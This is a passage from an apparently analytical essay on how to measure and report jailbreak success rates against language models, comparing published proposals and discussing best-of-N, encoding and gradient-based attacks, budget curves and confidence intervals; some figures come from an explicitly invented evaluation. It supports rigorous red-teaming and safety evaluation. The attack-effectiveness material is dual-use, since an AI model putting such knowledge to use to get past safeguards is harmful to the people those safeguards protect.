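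*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement between repeated runs to narrow confidence intervals. On a coding benchmark, with 1,100 outputs per model configuration, its intervals were on average narrower than those from uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 configurations, and the median reduction in width was 30.6%. Agreement is less informative about determined attackers, because ten attempts on a target can all fail, and so agree perfectly, even if the target would break within 10,000 attempts.

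### How published proposals compare

Maple and colleagues propose that researchers report the success rate for every setting of an attack they try, along with the best rate, the mean rate and the share of targets that at least one setting breaks. They also define a Variant Sensitivity Measure,

(best rate − mean rate)/best rate,

which is near zero when all settings work equally well and near one when the best setting is far above average. They tested 36 settings of an attack that encodes requests on the open model Mistral 7B. The best setting broke 81% of targets, the average setting broke 16%, and all 36 together broke 100%. The sensitivity measure was 0.80.

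That measure depends heavily on which settings the researchers include. Six of the 36 settings used the most effective value of one parameter and averaged 66%. If Maple and colleagues had tested only those six, the measure would have been 0.19, even though the best setting would have been the same. As in their tests of PAIR, some of the combined rate may also come from the extra attempts, here 36 per target. Publishing the results for each target, with independent repetition as a baseline, would solve both problems.

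Chouldechova and colleagues want every success rate tied to a stated threat model with three parts: what counts as success, which harmful requests the attacker might make, and what resources and information the attacker has.

They also recommend checking that the requests are really harmful. They examined ten requests from one published benchmark that were meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activities. Only one was a clear violation, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A high success rate on such requests may mean only that the model answered questions it should answer. Specifying a threat model makes success rates comparable, but researchers can specify one with a single attacker budget and learn nothing about the tail.

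The October 2026 proposal by Nguyen and colleagues is the most detailed of the three. They ask researchers to keep every prompt and response in order, including failed calls and retries, and to count calls to the target, the attacker model and the judge separately. They want unaltered requests tested with the same number of responses as the attack. They also recommend scoring the final results with a different judge from the one that guided the search, and repeating the whole evaluation to see how much the results vary. Their own study did not repeat the full evaluation or document a history of attempts for each request.

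The proposal to publish a curve of attack success against budget covers much of what a reader needs. But it doesn't mention censored targets, quantiles or extrapolation, so a report could follow it closely and still present an unbroken target as safe.

### Objections

At 4.4 cents per attempt, running the best-of-N tests in the invented evaluation to 10,000 attempts would cost about $7,100, including $880 for the first 20,000 attempts. Reviewers would also read 1,338 responses, which would take about 45 hours at two minutes each. A large developer can easily afford this, but a small research group may not be able to, and testing an agent that spends a dollar on each attempt would cost about $161,000. A group that can afford only the first stage can still publish nearly every item in the format, with 100 as the largest budget. Maple and colleagues say of their own proposal that researchers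 often run several settings anyway, so most of the extra work is in reporting them.

Fuller reports may also help attackers. Menon and Cheng acknowledge that their results could reveal which methods are more effective at eliciting harmful content. Success rates and counts contain no prompts, but an attacker can use a table of which methods work on which kinds of request to decide where to start. Developers can reduce this risk by replacing the requests with code numbers, withholding new methods until they have fixed the weakness, and giving the complete records only to trusted evaluators. Nguyen and colleagues would publish the text of every request, which seems unnecessary for the most dangerous topics if an outside evaluator can check it. The shape of the curve is much less sensitive, since anyone with an account can discover that repeated attempts help.

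A third worry is that a fitted curve with narrow bands can look more certain than the data behind it. In the invented evaluation, a forecast from the first 100 attempts, using the formula of Feng and colleagues, gives a success rate of 87% at 10,000 attempts, with a 95% interval of 81% to 91%. Actually testing to 10,000 attempts gives a wider interval, 79% to 93%. The forecast looks more precise only because its interval is calculated as if the Beta distribution and the measured 49% were exact. This is a reason to show forecasts separately and under several shapes.

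Intervals can also be too narrow when a test has no successes. In one such test by Zhang and colleagues, the bootstrap, which resamples the observed data, gave an interval from 0% to 0%. They reported an exact upper limit of 3.6% instead.

Decision-makers often want one number, and Ehghaghi and colleagues propose the computation needed to break half the requests. They adapt this measure from the "work factor" in classical security, which is the effort needed to breach a system. Their measure is close to a median, so a few very hard targets barely affect it. When an attack breaks fewer than half the requests, they record the computation as infinite. In one of their tests, a gradient-based attack had broken 31% of requests when it stopped after ten steps. Recording "more than ten steps" would be more accurate, because a longer attack might have reached half.

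Nguyen and colleagues warn that any single indicator hides how much each factor contributed. If a decision requires one number, the decision-maker should first say which attacker matters, and the report can then give the success rate at that attacker's budget. In the invented evaluation, that rate is 87% (interval 79% to 93%) for an attacker willing to make 10,000 attempts on a particular request and 2.4% for one who will try once.

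### Wording the claims

The statements in the left column below follow from the invented evaluation. Those on the right go further than its evidence.

| Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|
| Best-of-N broke 98 of 200 targets within 100 attempts each. | The model resists half of all attacks. |
| Half the targets broke within about 110 attempts, and more than a tenth probably take over 10,000. | Breaking a target takes 42 attempts on average. |
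| Ten of the 40 survivors tested further withstood 10,000 attempts with this method. | Those ten requests are safe. |
| Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the unbroken share fell roughly as a power law with an exponent of 0.3. | The average cost of an attack is infinite. |
| At 100,000 attempts, the success rate would be 94% under a power law and 96% under a lognormal. | The success rate at 100,000 attempts is 94%. |
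| The adaptive attack did no better than independent repetition over 100 attempts. | Adaptive attacks do not work on this model. |

The figure of 42 attempts in the second row is 1 divided by 2.4%, which is the average number of attempts only for an attacker who would accept any answer.

A comparison between models should also state the budgets, attack and judge it covers. A test can support the claim that "model C had a lower success rate than model D at every budget from 1 to 10,000 attempts, under the same attack and judge." The claim that "model C is safer than model D" is broader, because it also covers larger budgets and attacks that nobody has tried.
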